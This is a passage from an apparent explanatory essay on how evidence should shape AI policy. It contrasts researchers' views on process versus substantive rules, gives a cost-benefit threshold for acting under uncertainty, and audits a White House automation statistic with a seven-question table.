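Casper and colleagues argue that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by asking for more research. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that those demanding evidence about AI are doing so. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 contributors to the 2024 version had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. That is a fair complaint about disclosure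 and a reason to read the version's argument closely, but it doesn't refute the argument.

The most useful idea from Casper and colleagues is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. The researchers accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

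They are less convincing on cost. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" but don't estimate its cost, an odd omission in a paper about evidence. Process rules can also be more burdensome than a food label. California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans or face legal penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, writing that AI policy must be "based on empirical evidence and science". This link between evidence and a policy decision is better documented than any involving the 47% figure, though in this case a lack of evidence influenced the decision.

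The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group reserved its high standard for policies that are hard to reverse, and in 2024 it too called for incident reporting and monitoring. The groups mainly disagree about measures in between, such as SB 1047, and about who should have to prove their case when too little is known. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

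### When the exact number matters

Haldane's remark about insurance suggests a way to tell whether a decision depends on a figure. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would save *B* if some harm occurred. Ignoring other effects, it is worth adopting if the probability of the harm is

$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

If a retraining system costs $2 billion and would save $20 billion in a sudden wave of job losses, it is worth building if the chance of such a wave is above 10%. An official who puts the chance at 80% and one who puts it at 15% should both build it. A critic who proves that the 80% was nonsense would still need evidence that the chance is below 10%, or that retraining doesn't work, to show that the system is a waste of money.

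A bad number discredits the argument that relied on it, but the risk or benefit may be as real as before. Even if the Senate's figure of 100 million is worthless, the other evidence on AI and jobs is unchanged, including the payroll study's finding about young workers. A minister who cancelled a good AI programme because "95% of projects fail" would make a similar mistake in the other direction. People should doubt the risk itself more only if the number was a large part of their reason for believing in it. They can rely that heavily on one number without noticing when several estimates share a source, as the 47%, the 15 million and the World Bank's two-thirds do.

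### A test for figures in policy documents

Asking seven questions reveals most of the problems in these cases. The table applies them to the December 2016 claim that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation.

| Question | Answer for the 83% |
|---|---|
| Does the source contain the figure? | Yes, but the February 2016 chart gives it as a median probability, not a share of jobs. |
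| What quantity does it measure? | The middle score among low-paid occupations in a model of which jobs machines could fully do. "Come under pressure" has no definition. |
| What is the denominator? | It changed from occupations to jobs. The wage is also the occupation's median, so some workers in the group earned more than $20. |
| What date and technology does it describe? | Wages in 2010 and machines in 2013, before modern language models. The calculation has no deadline. |
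| How uncertain is it? | The White House gave no range, and everything depends on 70 hand-made labels. |
| Who gains from it? | The administration was promoting job training, and the Oxford Martin School (2016) publicised the use of its researchers' work. Neither fact suggests that anyone altered the number. |
| Has anyone replicated it independently? | No. The OECD paper found less-educated Americans at much higher risk than graduates, but it relied on the same labels. |

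It is wrong to describe the 83% as a share of jobs, but the council's economists did find that low-paid occupations were typically rated much easier to automate with the technology of 2013 than well-paid ones. Those ratings were based on 70 occupations that researchers labelled by hand.
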